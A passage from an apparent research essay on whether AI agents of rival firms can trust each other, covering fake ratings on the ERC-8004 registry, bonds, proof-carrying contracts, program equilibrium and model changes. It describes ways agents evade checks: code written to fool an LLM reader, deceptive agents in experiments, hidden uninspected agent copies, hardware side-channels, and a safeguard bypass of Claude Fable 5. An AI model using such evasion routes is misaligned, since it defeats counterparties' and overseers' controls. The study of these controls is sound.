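ERC-8004 is a public standard that gives AI agents identities and reputations on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single organisation controls. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its registered owner or operator can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, including 173,473 registered agents.

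| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers' ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

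Most of these identities do not correspond to a working service. Some platforms register identities in bulk and distribute them to users, so an identity without a working service isn't necessarily fraudulent.

The ratings are more troubling. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds, directly or through intermediaries, from a common source. This is circumstantial evidence of common control, because unrelated people can share a funding source. But some groups of linked reviewers also rated long lists of agents, repeating the same scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

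Owners can easily evade the ban on rating their own agents by opening a second account. For scores on a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed only one more perfect rating to raise its average above 90. On Base this would cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments. Ratings also have almost no limits on size, so a rival could destroy a security-seeker's honestly earned reputation for less than a cent. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

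The designers of ERC-8004 did not intend a raw average of ratings to measure trust. They warn about fake reviewers in the standard and expect other services to filter the ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found that the systems they had in mind for judging reviewers did not yet exist. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet in use on these blockchains.

These findings undermine the restraint in Gatta and colleagues' model, which relies on an agent having to rebuild its reputation through honest work. An agent that can buy a long and excellent record for a few dollars loses little by abandoning its old one.

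Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians instead of averages, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring evidence of a transaction behind each rating. Requiring a payment may not help much, because an owner can pay its own agent from another account and then get the money back. In their survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (2025, since updated with data to September 2026), Shen, Zhang and colleagues examined payments on Base made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services. On the busiest day by value, at least 42% of the $103,687 transferred was the same money moving from account to account.

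The survey also counted 530,266 ERC-8004 registrations on 16 blockchains by September 2026. On Avalanche, one of those blockchains, 54 addresses had registered an average of 33.5 agents each. B's agent therefore can't tell from the number of registered agents how many separate parties control them.

### One bond for five counterparties

Money that someone else holds passes the test best. If the cluster's operator confiscates firm A's credits, firm A can't recover them by restoring a backup or renaming its agent. But firm A may be able to use the same credits to reassure several counterparties at once.

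In the earlier example, trust was worth 10 to a security-seeker and 16 to an expansionist. A bond of 20 cost 1 to hold and had an 80% chance of being forfeited after a betrayal. Suppose firm A shows the same bond to five counterparties, and its agent exploits all five before the operator can react. The agent gains 80, loses an expected 16 in forfeiture and 1 in holding costs, and makes a profit of 63.

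| Counterparties | Security-seeker, one shared bond | Expansionist, one shared bond | Security-seeker, a bond of 20 for each | Expansionist, a bond of 20 for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| 2 | 19 | 15 | 18 | −2 |
| 5 | 49 | 63 | 45 | −5 |

The shared bond becomes useless with as few as two counterparties. Better detection would not fix this, because an agent certain to forfeit the bond would still gain 59 by exploiting all five counterparties. Each counterparty needs either its own separate bond or a shared bond that grows with the total the agent could take from all of them.

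In this example, separate bonds reduce a security-seeker's total gain from five counterparties only from 49 to 45, but firm A has to tie up 100 credits instead of 20. A shared bond could be somewhat smaller than 100 if the operator confiscated all of it after detecting any one betrayal. With five independent chances of detection, the agent would almost certainly be caught at least once, so a bond of slightly more than 80 would deter it from exploiting all five counterparties.

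B's agent also has to know what else the bond secures. The operator could publish a list of the claims on each bond, but the list would omit any promises firm A had made elsewhere that were backed by the same credits. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes limiting the total penalties an agent could owe under all its active contracts, based on how well it performed in tests of its reliability under pressure. However, the penalties an agent could owe may be smaller than the amount it could steal. The limit also applies to each agent separately, so a firm with five registered copies might have five limits unless the system counted the copies together.

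### Who pays for the collateral

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose a payment system for AI agents called the Agentic Risk Standard. For an ordinary job, a third party holds the client's fee in escrow and releases it only if the work passes an agreed check. Escrow protects the fee but not any other money the agent needs to do the job. When a job requires such money, the client can also buy cover from an underwriter, which compensates the client if the job fails. The underwriter may require the agent to post collateral, which works like a bond.

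In a worked example, a client asks an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The client pays a $2 fee into escrow and a $0.20 premium to the underwriter, and the agent posts $1 as collateral. If the agent takes the $10 and the policy covers the whole loss, the client gets back $1 from the collateral and $9 from the underwriter.

The arrangement protects the client but gives the agent little reason to be honest. An honest agent earns $2, while a thief keeps $10 and loses $1 in collateral. If the agent cared only about this job, the collateral would have to be at least $8 for honesty to earn as much as theft. The underwriter, instead of the client, now has to tell honest agents from thieves, and its $0.20 premium covers its losses only if fewer than about one job in 45 ends in theft.

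The client pays the premium directly. The agent's principal ties up the collateral and may pass that cost on through a higher fee. If the agent refuses to post collateral, the client can cancel the job or go ahead without cover.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter knew each job's true risk and set premiums equal to its expected losses, clients bought cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. Adding 10% to the premiums kept it solvent. Doubling them instead meant that clients bought cover for only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. When the underwriter missed all the risk, cover became so cheap that clients bought it for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost far more money.

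Hua and colleagues assumed that an agent would agree to post collateral 90% of the time if the required amount was negligible, and 10% of the time if it had to match the client's money in full. Their simulation therefore does not show how much collateral agents would agree to post. They did not study small agents separately.

Payment data suggest that small agents would struggle with the cost of handling collateral as well as its size. Shen and colleagues found that the median x402 payment on Base was $0.0012. Posting a rating on the same blockchain costs more than twice as much. If locking up a deposit costs about the same as posting a rating, a separate deposit for each payment makes no sense. A single deposit could cover many payments, but it would have to be large enough for all the business in progress at once.

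On the cluster, the required bond depends on how much damage an agent could do, regardless of how much it earns. A small firm whose agent has administrative access would therefore need the same bond of 20 as a large firm. An underwriter could lend it the bond, but a borrowed bond deters less. Suppose an underwriter posts the whole bond for a premium of 2. The expansionist then loses nothing when the operator confiscates the bond, so it gains 14 from B's trust, while a security-seeker gains 8. To deter the expansionist, firm A would have to put up at least 17.5 of the 20 itself, unless the underwriter could recover the loss from firm A afterwards. Whether it could depends on firm A's legal liability for its agent.

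A small firm may do better to reduce its agent's permissions. If narrower access cut the gain from exploiting B's trust from 16 to 4, a bond of 5 would be enough. B's agent would then need a way to check that the access was that narrow.

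## Proofs and inspection that restrict what an agent can do

If B's agent could verify that A's agent was unable to lock it out, B's agent would not need to estimate how much firm A would mind losing a bond. A foreclosure guarantee would achieve this by changing a whole model. Computer scientists have developed narrower methods, in which agents read each other's programs or a trusted system checks each action beforehand.

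### Programs that read each other

An agent that has been locked out may have no next round to retaliate in. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how two players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the other before acting. The idea relies on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

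The simplest such program compares the two files, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise. Suppose both firms on the cluster are expansionist, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first section, and both submit this program to control their agents. The files match, so both agents hold back and each firm gets 1. If firm A submits anything else, B's program finds a mismatch and locks A out, so A gets at most 0. Neither firm can gain by changing only its own program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium.

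An expansionist would receive 1.5 for locking out an agent that holds back, but no program can get that payoff here, because B's program holds back only against a copy of itself. The arrangement therefore restrains both types without revealing which type an agent is. The firms also still face a coordination problem, since it is also an equilibrium for both programs to always lock each other out.

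Exact matching fails over trivial differences. If a programmer at firm B renames a variable, the files no longer match and the agents refuse to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that programs of this kind would split into hostile cliques. A firm could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to judge each one in advance.

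### Proofs and simulations instead of matching

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its logic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it. The outcome when two FairBots meet is less obvious, because each seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

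Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let *P* be the statement that they both cooperate. Anyone who reads their code can prove that if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true, because both programs would find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem says that a system of logic able to prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" can also prove *P* itself. So the proof exists, and both programs find it. This works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages.

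A real program can't search forever, but the result still holds if each program looks only for proofs up to a fixed length, as long as that length is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises the theory of such limited programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed running the opponent's program instead of proving things about it. With a small probability *ε*, Oesterheld's program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually ends when one of them cooperates without simulating. If *ε* is 1%, the chain averages 99 simulations.

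On the cluster, this program would hold back 1% of the time against an opponent that always locks the other agent out. The opponent would get an average of 0.015, far less than the 1 it would get from peace, and the program's owner would lose an average of 0.02. A smaller *ε* would reduce the loss but require more simulations. The method also assumes that the opponent can't tell whether it is being simulated.

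With three players, each simulation can start two more, and the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which limit how deep the simulations go.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the two repairs, FairBot and the simulating program, cooperate with each other, whereas the program that demands an exact copy cooperates with neither. Two firms could therefore choose different repairs without consulting each other, and their programs would still cooperate.

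AI agents are much harder to analyse than these short programs. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suggest having agents write their strategies as readable code, which the other side's language models can interpret approximately. For instance, A's agent could remain a language model but leave any decision about lock-outs to a short program that B's agent can read.

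### Language models as readers and authors

Language models can read such code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name.

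Newer models would probably do better, but these strategies came from a public library and weren't written to fool a reader. An expansionist could write many programs, test them on a copy of the model that B's agent uses, and submit one that the model misreads, a weakness that a proof checker doesn't have.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Each agent wrote ten programs in sequence, and before writing each one after the first, it could read the opponent's previous program. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to maximise it without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

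The deceptive agents often tried to exploit weaknesses in their opponents' programs, and only they frequently used code designed to mislead. But they did not do much better than their opponents, and they exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon stopped analysing each other's code during play and settled on variants of tit-for-tat.

The researchers then used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of agent would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the pure payoff-maximisers took over. Even with perfect access to each other's code, these agents did not reliably cooperate. The experiment did not include formal proofs.

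### A contract that checks every action

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) check an agent's actions rather than the agent itself. Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission.

The two sides first agree on clauses precise enough for a computer to check. Spending may not exceed €2,000, only the consulate may receive the passport, and every hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from an AI model and prompt that both sides choose in advance. The family pays the agency's separate €300 fee into escrow.

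The agent runs inside a system called the Airlock, which also holds the passport and the escrow. Both sides can read the Airlock's code. They use attestation, which is cryptographic evidence rooted in the machine's hardware, to confirm that the machine is running that code.

The agent can affect the outside world only through tools that the Airlock controls, and it must supply a proof with each request. The Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved, which is that the action will keep every clause true regardless of what the outside service does or what facts the agent can't see. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent can try again.

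| What the agency's agent attempts | Result |
|---|---|
| Book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejected, because the hotel has no rating |
| Have the Belvedere rated, then ask again for a better rating | A rating of 5 both times, because the Airlock keeps the first answer |
| Book the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for €900 | Accepted |
| Send the passport to an address from a fraudulent email | Rejected, because the address is not the consulate's |
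| Collect the fee before the visa arrives | Rejected, because the job is unfinished |
| Collect the fee once all three nights are booked and the visa is granted | The Airlock pays the €300 without asking the family |

After the €900 booking, the agent can prove that a further booking is within the budget only if it costs €1,100 or less. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock returns the escrow to the family.

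The cluster's operator could run an Airlock that holds firm A's administrative credentials and enforces a clause that B's jobs must keep their access. A's agent could still delete an account after proving that the account isn't one of B's. Firm A would give up the ability to lock B out but keep most other uses of its access. Because the Airlock checks actions, the restriction would hold even if firm A retrained its agent.

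This contract would restrain an expansionist without identifying it, as a bond would. A bond's effect depends on the value of a lock-out, but the contract works the same way whether a lock-out is worth 16 or 160. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far covered only one agent under one contract, and the cluster has two agents. They leave the case of several agents acting on shared resources to a second paper.

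### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the protections in the contract hold from its start until it closes, including while an action is under way, even if the agent is malicious. The Airlock pays the fee only if the job is complete. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock begins either payment or termination by then. The theorems don't guarantee that the agent will finish the job or that a bank will complete a transfer. The accompanying Lean code contains checked proofs and their assumptions.

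Each proof relies partly on the assumption that its mathematical model of a tool includes everything the real tool might do. If a hotel adds a fee that the model of the booking tool leaves out, the agent can prove that a booking is within the budget when it isn't. If restarting a machine on the cluster also erases B's login keys, and the model omits this, A's agent can prove that a harmful restart is harmless.

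The agent must also have no way around the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues run the agent in a sandbox with no network connection, except possibly to the company that hosts its model. That company would then see whatever the agent sent it.

The hardest assumption to check is that the contract matches what the parties intend. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, allows bookings that don't fit together. On the cluster, a clause protecting B's access would not stop A's agent from taking all the processors, which could hurt B almost as much as being locked out. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI agents to look for such gaps before the parties sign, but they haven't tested this.

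### Hidden copies and unchecked machines

Attestation shows which software is running on only one machine, so Firm A could keep a second, uninspected copy of its agent elsewhere. If the Airlock only confines the first copy, the second might log in to the cluster with other credentials, but if the cluster accepts administrative commands only from the Airlock, the second copy has no credentials that work. It is therefore safer for B to restrict access to the cluster than to restrict a particular agent.

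A second copy could still look for flaws in the cluster's software or in the Airlock. The hardware is also vulnerable. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites attacks that extract secrets from protected hardware by observing its timing or its pattern of memory use. A more capable agent can't get a false statement past a sound checker, but it may be better at finding such flaws, so B's agent would still need backups.

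### What inspection gives away

Others who can read an agent's program may learn how to exploit it. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, a successor to FairBot, to defect against programs that always cooperate. PrudentBot could easily exploit an agent whose published program always holds back.

Disclosure may still be worthwhile. Suppose firm A estimates a 30% chance that B's agent is expansionist and a 20% chance that its own code contains a flaw that would let B take over the cluster. If losing the cluster would lower A's payoff by 40, showing B the code lowers A's expected payoff by 2.4, well below the 10 that trust was worth in earlier examples. But firm A can't take the disclosure back, so B's agent could still exploit a flaw if it turned hostile later.

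The economist Kenneth Arrow described a similar problem in selling information. A buyer wants to see the information before paying, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. Schlegel and Sun propose an inspector that can commit to forgetting what it sees. Firm B could send a copy of its agent into an attested machine, where it would read A's code, report only whether A's agent can carry out a lock-out, and then be erased. Even a yes or no reveals something, so firm A would need to limit the number of questions. A's secrets could also get out if the hardware leaked data.

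Proof-Carrying Contracts require less disclosure because the other side never needs to see the agent's model or reasoning. But both sides can read the Airlock's log of accepted requests. On the cluster, B might use it to work out when firm A is busiest.

### The cost of finding proofs

Checking a proof is usually quick, but finding one can be slow, and no general method can prove or disprove every statement a contract might produce. A's agent might know that an action is safe and still fail to prove it in time. This would matter most in an emergency, when a delay could do as much damage as the attack.

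Ciliberto and colleagues expect AI systems that specialise in proofs to do much of this work, and most routine requests to need only simple arithmetic or a check of a few cases. They have not yet measured how often agents find the necessary proofs in time, or the overhead of the whole arrangement. A useful test would have to count completed work as well as contract violations, because an Airlock could avoid all violations by rejecting every request.

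### Can a restriction grow in steps?

A firm could introduce a verified restriction gradually, as GRIT would require, because a contract can cover a single tool and expire after a day. Firm A could first put its power to pause B's jobs behind the Airlock, then its control of the queue, and finally its power to revoke credentials. Ciliberto and colleagues divide tools into modules so that later contracts can reuse earlier proofs. Someone must still check that the modules don't interfere with one another, since a tool that is harmless alone may undermine the protection another provides.

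The early steps, like GRIT's small first ones, would reveal little about firm A's motives, but they would help test the Airlock. If the model of the pause tool leaves out an effect, the firms may discover this when B loses an hour of work instead of the whole cluster. An expansionist that noticed the omission first would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

If firm A took the last step alone, it would break Osgood's rule about keeping the power to retaliate, because it could no longer answer a lock-out with one of its own. A contract could avoid this by restricting both firms at once. In the travel example, the Airlock starts the contract only when it holds the escrow. On the cluster, the Airlock could wait until it held both firms' administrative credentials. Neither firm would then have to go first, though this would be a negotiated agreement, not a unilateral initiative.

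Firms can also choose how much of their code to open to inspection. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs spread.

For a single expansionist, however, the benefit may come all at once. Suppose peace is worth 10 to it, a successful lock-out is worth 16, and it gets nothing if an inspection exposes its plan beforehand. It will prefer peace once the chance of exposure exceeds 37.5%. If a lock-out is worth 160, the threshold rises to about 94%. In that case, Firm A could open its code a little further every day for months, and the expansionist's best choice would not change until inspection was almost certain to expose a planned lock-out.

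## Whether an agent's signal binds its principals

Firm A decides what its agent will do next week. Most of what B's agent can learn about A's agent, such as whether it reciprocates steps or passes a test, concerns software that firm A can change once B relies on it. An Airlock would still work if firm A changed the model, because it checks actions.

### Sending an agent with fixed instructions

Delegation can make a commitment more believable. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If a board of directors has authorised the buyer's agent to pay no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, a seller who knows this must accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains from being unable to offer more. A messenger has the same effect if the principal is too far away to send new orders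 in time.

Schelling's logic about hard bargaining also applies to restraint. If firm A orders its agent never to lock B out and cannot withdraw the order, B can rely on the agent regardless of what firm A wants. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper in game theory, likewise describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits the player who sent it.

This works only if the other side can see the instructions and the principal can't change them. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, examined contracts between principal and agent that the other side can't see. Such a contract commits nobody if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating an agent, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they do, terms a principal writes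 for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk with the agent, may commit the agent as a side effect.

The software equivalent might be firm A narrowing its agent's permissions because it fears the agent's mistakes. Firm A has its own reason to keep that restriction, so B can rely on it more than on one that firm A adopted to please B.

Renegotiation is a more general problem. A commitment matters only if it would sometimes make the agent do something that its principal no longer wants. Principal and agent can then both gain by replacing the contract, and an opponent who foresees this will ignore the contract from the start. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, show that a commitment can keep some of its effect if one party to the contract can't see what the opponent did. In their model, that party may refuse new terms because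 it can't tell whether they are a good deal. This keeps the commitment credible in their example of a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but not in their example of two players who want to coordinate and prefer different outcomes.

An AI agent is itself almost no obstacle to a principal that wants to break the peace. Suppose peace is worth 10 to firm A and a lock-out is worth 16, and firm A has promised a human administrator a bonus of 3 for keeping the peace. Firm A can offer slightly more than 3 for a lock-out and still gain almost 6 over keeping the peace, but it has to persuade the administrator, who may refuse or tell someone. With an AI agent, firm A may only have to edit a prompt. Any obstacle has to come from outside the agent, for instance from the cluster's operator or a court.

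### What firm A can change

Changing the prompt takes seconds and doesn't alter the model's weights, so checking only the weights would miss it. Retraining takes longer but can be cheap for anyone who has the weights. Patell and Guest cite a 2023 experiment in which Lermen and colleagues efficiently undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

If firm A rents its model from a developer, it may never hold the weights, but it can still move the agent's credentials to a different model, including one whose weights anyone can download. It can also switch the agent off. This could harm B, because firm A's employees may keep the credentials, and if the agent had promised to warn B before any change, the warnings would stop.

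A rented model can also change without firm A's consent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes a chain of delegation in which a financial institution relies on an agent, the agent relies on a model and perhaps on other agents, and each depends on software that someone else controls. So B's evidence about A's agent is partly evidence about companies B has never dealt with.

### How fast evidence about intentions goes stale

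Standard signalling models assume that a party's type never changes. Patell and Guest call the failure of this assumption the type shift problem. A government can get new leaders, or its existing leaders can change their aims, and rivals may expect a restrained government to become aggressive once it has great power.

In their model, State A is restrained when it signals but has a probability *p* of becoming aggressive before its advantage arrives. State B loses *c* if it attacks now and *V*ᴮ if A later exploits it. B holds back only if

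*p* ≤ *c* / *V*ᴮ.

With the losses set earlier, 5 for a war and 50 for exploitation, the limit is 10%, even if B is certain that A means well today.

The condition assumes that a newly aggressive A would exploit its advantage. If A faced a penalty large enough to deter even an aggressive government, the change of type would make no difference. Type shift therefore weakens evidence about motives more than it weakens a sufficiently large bond, though firm A's bond would have to be large enough to deter the most aggressive management it might plausibly acquire.

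Patell and Guest allow for one change, but firm A could change its agent or its aims in any month. Suppose B's agent starts with a probability *P* that its counterpart is security-seeking, and a security-seeking counterpart has a chance *q* of becoming expansionist each month and never changes back. After *n* months without new evidence, the probability has fallen to

*P*(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

In the first section's example, peace required a probability of at least 80%. The table shows how many full months the estimate stays at or above that level.

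| Monthly chance of a change | Starting from 95% | Starting from certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 months | 22 months |
| 3% | 5 months | 7 months |
| 10% | 1 month | 2 months |

If the chance that firm A changes its agent is 3% a month, perfect proof of the agent's present intentions can be relied on for only two months longer than good evidence. Reducing that chance to 1% adds a year. B's agent may therefore do better to ask for limits on how firm A can change its agent than for stronger proof of the agent's present intentions.

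If expansionists can also become security-seeking, with a monthly chance *r*, the estimate drifts towards *r*/(*q* + *r*) whatever its starting value. With *q* at 3% and *r* at 1%, it drifts towards 25%, and the original evidence loses half its effect in 17 months.

The risk would be concentrated around new model versions and changes of management. Regular contact can keep the evidence up to date. Patell and Guest give this as one reason for continuous diplomacy, though they class private assurances as cheap talk. Two agents could repeat their tests every day, but a firm that had turned hostile would try to pass them.

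### Ways to bind the firm

B's agent can look for commitments that fall on firm A itself, so that they survive a change of software.

| Commitment | What survives if firm A changes its agent | How firm A might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with firm B | Firm A's liability for breaking it | It has too few assets, or B can't prove the breach |
| Bond funded by firm A | The threat of forfeiture, if the bond covers everything done with firm A's credentials | It waits until the bond is returned, or pays the holder to release it |
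| Attested version, with notice before changes | The delay before a new version can use the credentials | It changes something that the attestation doesn't cover |
| Published code of conduct | The risk to firm A's reputation | It rewrites the code, or never trains the model to follow it |

A contract has the advantage that the firm signs it. Gong explains that the legal principal remains a person or an institution even when software carries out the transaction. Suppose firm B has a 60% chance of proving in court that firm A arranged a lock-out. Damages would have to be about 27 to offset firm A's gain of 16. If firm A owns only 8, its expected loss is at most 4.8, so the contract will not deter it.

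Firm B also has to know whom to sue. Gong points out that in conventional finance an agent's owner has to pass identity checks and settle who is liable before the agent can trade. In decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain replace banks and brokers, an address controlled by software can trade without either. Guidance on agent safety may not fill this gap. Reid and colleagues discuss controls for agents that several organisations deploy under common rules, but leave out failures in which a human principal breaks those rules.

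A bond avoids the delay of a lawsuit but depends on whoever holds it. Schelling warned that a commitment backed by a third party is often weaker than it looks, because someone may pay the third party to release the signer. Suppose the cluster's operator must hand a forfeited bond of 20 to firm B, and so gains nothing by confiscating it. After a lock-out worth 16, firm A could offer the operator 5 to find no fault. After paying the bribe and 1 for the cost of holding the bond, firm A would still be 10 ahead. If the operator could keep forfeited bonds, it would refuse such a small bribe, but it would also profit from accusing honest agents. Schelling suggested giving such commitments to a specialist whose business would depend on its reputation for never renegotiating them.

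The date of repayment matters too. One of Patell and Guest's proposals is to return the assets a fixed time after a country reaches a specified level of AI development. Its rivals would then know how long they had to negotiate or catch up. B's agent would similarly know when its protection was due to end.

A more modest commitment would only delay a change of mind, as with Schelling's board of directors, who could change their instructions, but not before the sale was over. On the cluster, firm A could register its agent's weights, prompt and tools with the operator, which would use attestation to admit only that version. A new version would have to wait seven days for its credentials, and in that time B's agent could test it or move its own work elsewhere. The same delay would have to apply to firm A's human administrators, who could otherwise lock B out by hand.

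### Codes of conduct and published measurements

Many AI developers publish a model specification, which describes how they intend a model to behave. Patell and Guest suggest the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents. They think this would have some value as a signal even if American officials could easily get around it, and more if the rules for changing the document were public and auditors checked whenever someone removed a guarantee. Spending money to make models follow their specifications would be weaker evidence, because developers want obedient models anyway.

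Until a developer trains a model to follow its code, the code is only a statement of what the developer plans to do. Even a code that the model follows may protect only the firm that uses the agent. Suppose firm A's agent follows a code that ranks human control above finishing a task and requires it to accept shutdown. Firm A would have good reason to trust the agent, but if firm A turned hostile to firm B, the agent would follow firm A's new instructions unless the code also protected firm B.

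A developer could also publish measurements of its models, such as how well they predict unseen text. These would describe existing models without restricting what the developer trained next. A limit based on the same measure might not restrict it much either. If further training could make a model more capable without changing its score, a developer with expansionist aims could gain that capability while staying within the limit. The limit would then burden this developer less than one that also honoured its purpose, whereas a separating signal must burden the expansionist developer more.

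### A government withdraws a model

An outsider can override both the agent and its principal. On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's account of what followed.

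Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Lawfare describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

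Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and reported that the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use the next day with the new classifier, which also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

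Suppose firm A's agent had been running on Fable 5 and had spent early June reassuring B. On 12 June, firm A would have had to stop the agent with no notice or move it to another model just as abruptly. In July it could have gone back to Fable 5, but with different safeguards. B's agent would have faced up to three systems in three weeks, though neither firm A nor its agent had changed its aims. A bond would not have prevented this, because firm A would have lost the money for a decision the government made.

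The rules for such interventions are also hard to predict. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. The Center for American Progress argues that the controls turned a voluntary framework for powerful models into a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. By October the administration had not published that framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that it was unclear which models the framework covers.

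Two firms can prepare for an override by agreeing on what happens when a registered version of an agent becomes unavailable. The safest default for firm B is that the credentials of firm A's agent lapse and any replacement waits until the notice period ends. Firm A would lose work through no fault of its own, which it might accept if the same rule applied to firm B.

### Keeping the power to correct an agent

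A principal that could never change its agent would be easy to trust only if the agent had no serious faults. Patell and Guest's objection to locking in a model's goals applies here. If firm A's agent mistook ordinary maintenance for an attack and began slowing firm B's jobs, both firms would want A to be able to intervene.

Fixed commitments can also conflict. Schelling described two bargainers who each mail a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, and then lose a sale both wanted. Similarly, both firms might irrevocably order their agents never to give up the same block of processors. Neither agent could yield, even if both firms later wanted to share.

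Much of this conflict disappears if the notice period applies only when firm A starts a new version of its agent or restores a permission. Firm A would have to wait seven days before making those changes, but it could stop the agent or reduce its permissions at once. Suppose the agent's work is worth 1 a day, and the agent develops a fault that does 10 of damage each day it runs. Firm A would lose 70 if it had to leave the faulty agent running for the full notice period, but only 7 in missed work if it could stop the agent immediately and wait a week for the replacement.

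Urgent repairs are harder to fit into this rule. If firm A discovers a security flaw in its agent, it needs to install a fix before someone exploits it, but the fix creates a new version. Firm A could stop the agent for a week, or the operator could waive the delay after inspecting the change. The waiver should be the operator's decision, because a blanket exception for emergencies would let firm A pass off any change as a repair, and a veto for firm B would let a hostile B keep A's agent offline.

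## Language models in simulated security dilemmas and crises

Firm A's agent chooses its own moves between the firm's interventions. Most such agents run on large language models, and researchers have begun to put these models into games that resemble the standoff on the cluster.

### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) gave models a simple security dilemma. In each period, two agents running on the same model simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends when either agent attacks or after ten periods, but the agents don't know the ten-period limit.

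Chupilkin ranked the outcomes in words, without numbers. The best outcome for an agent is to attack while the other does nothing, the second best is mutual restraint, the third is mutual attack, and the worst is to do nothing while the other attacks. This is the expansionist's ranking from the first section, so the game pairs two expansionists that know each other's payoffs. It tests whether they can maintain restraint, but not whether a security-seeker can show that it is one.

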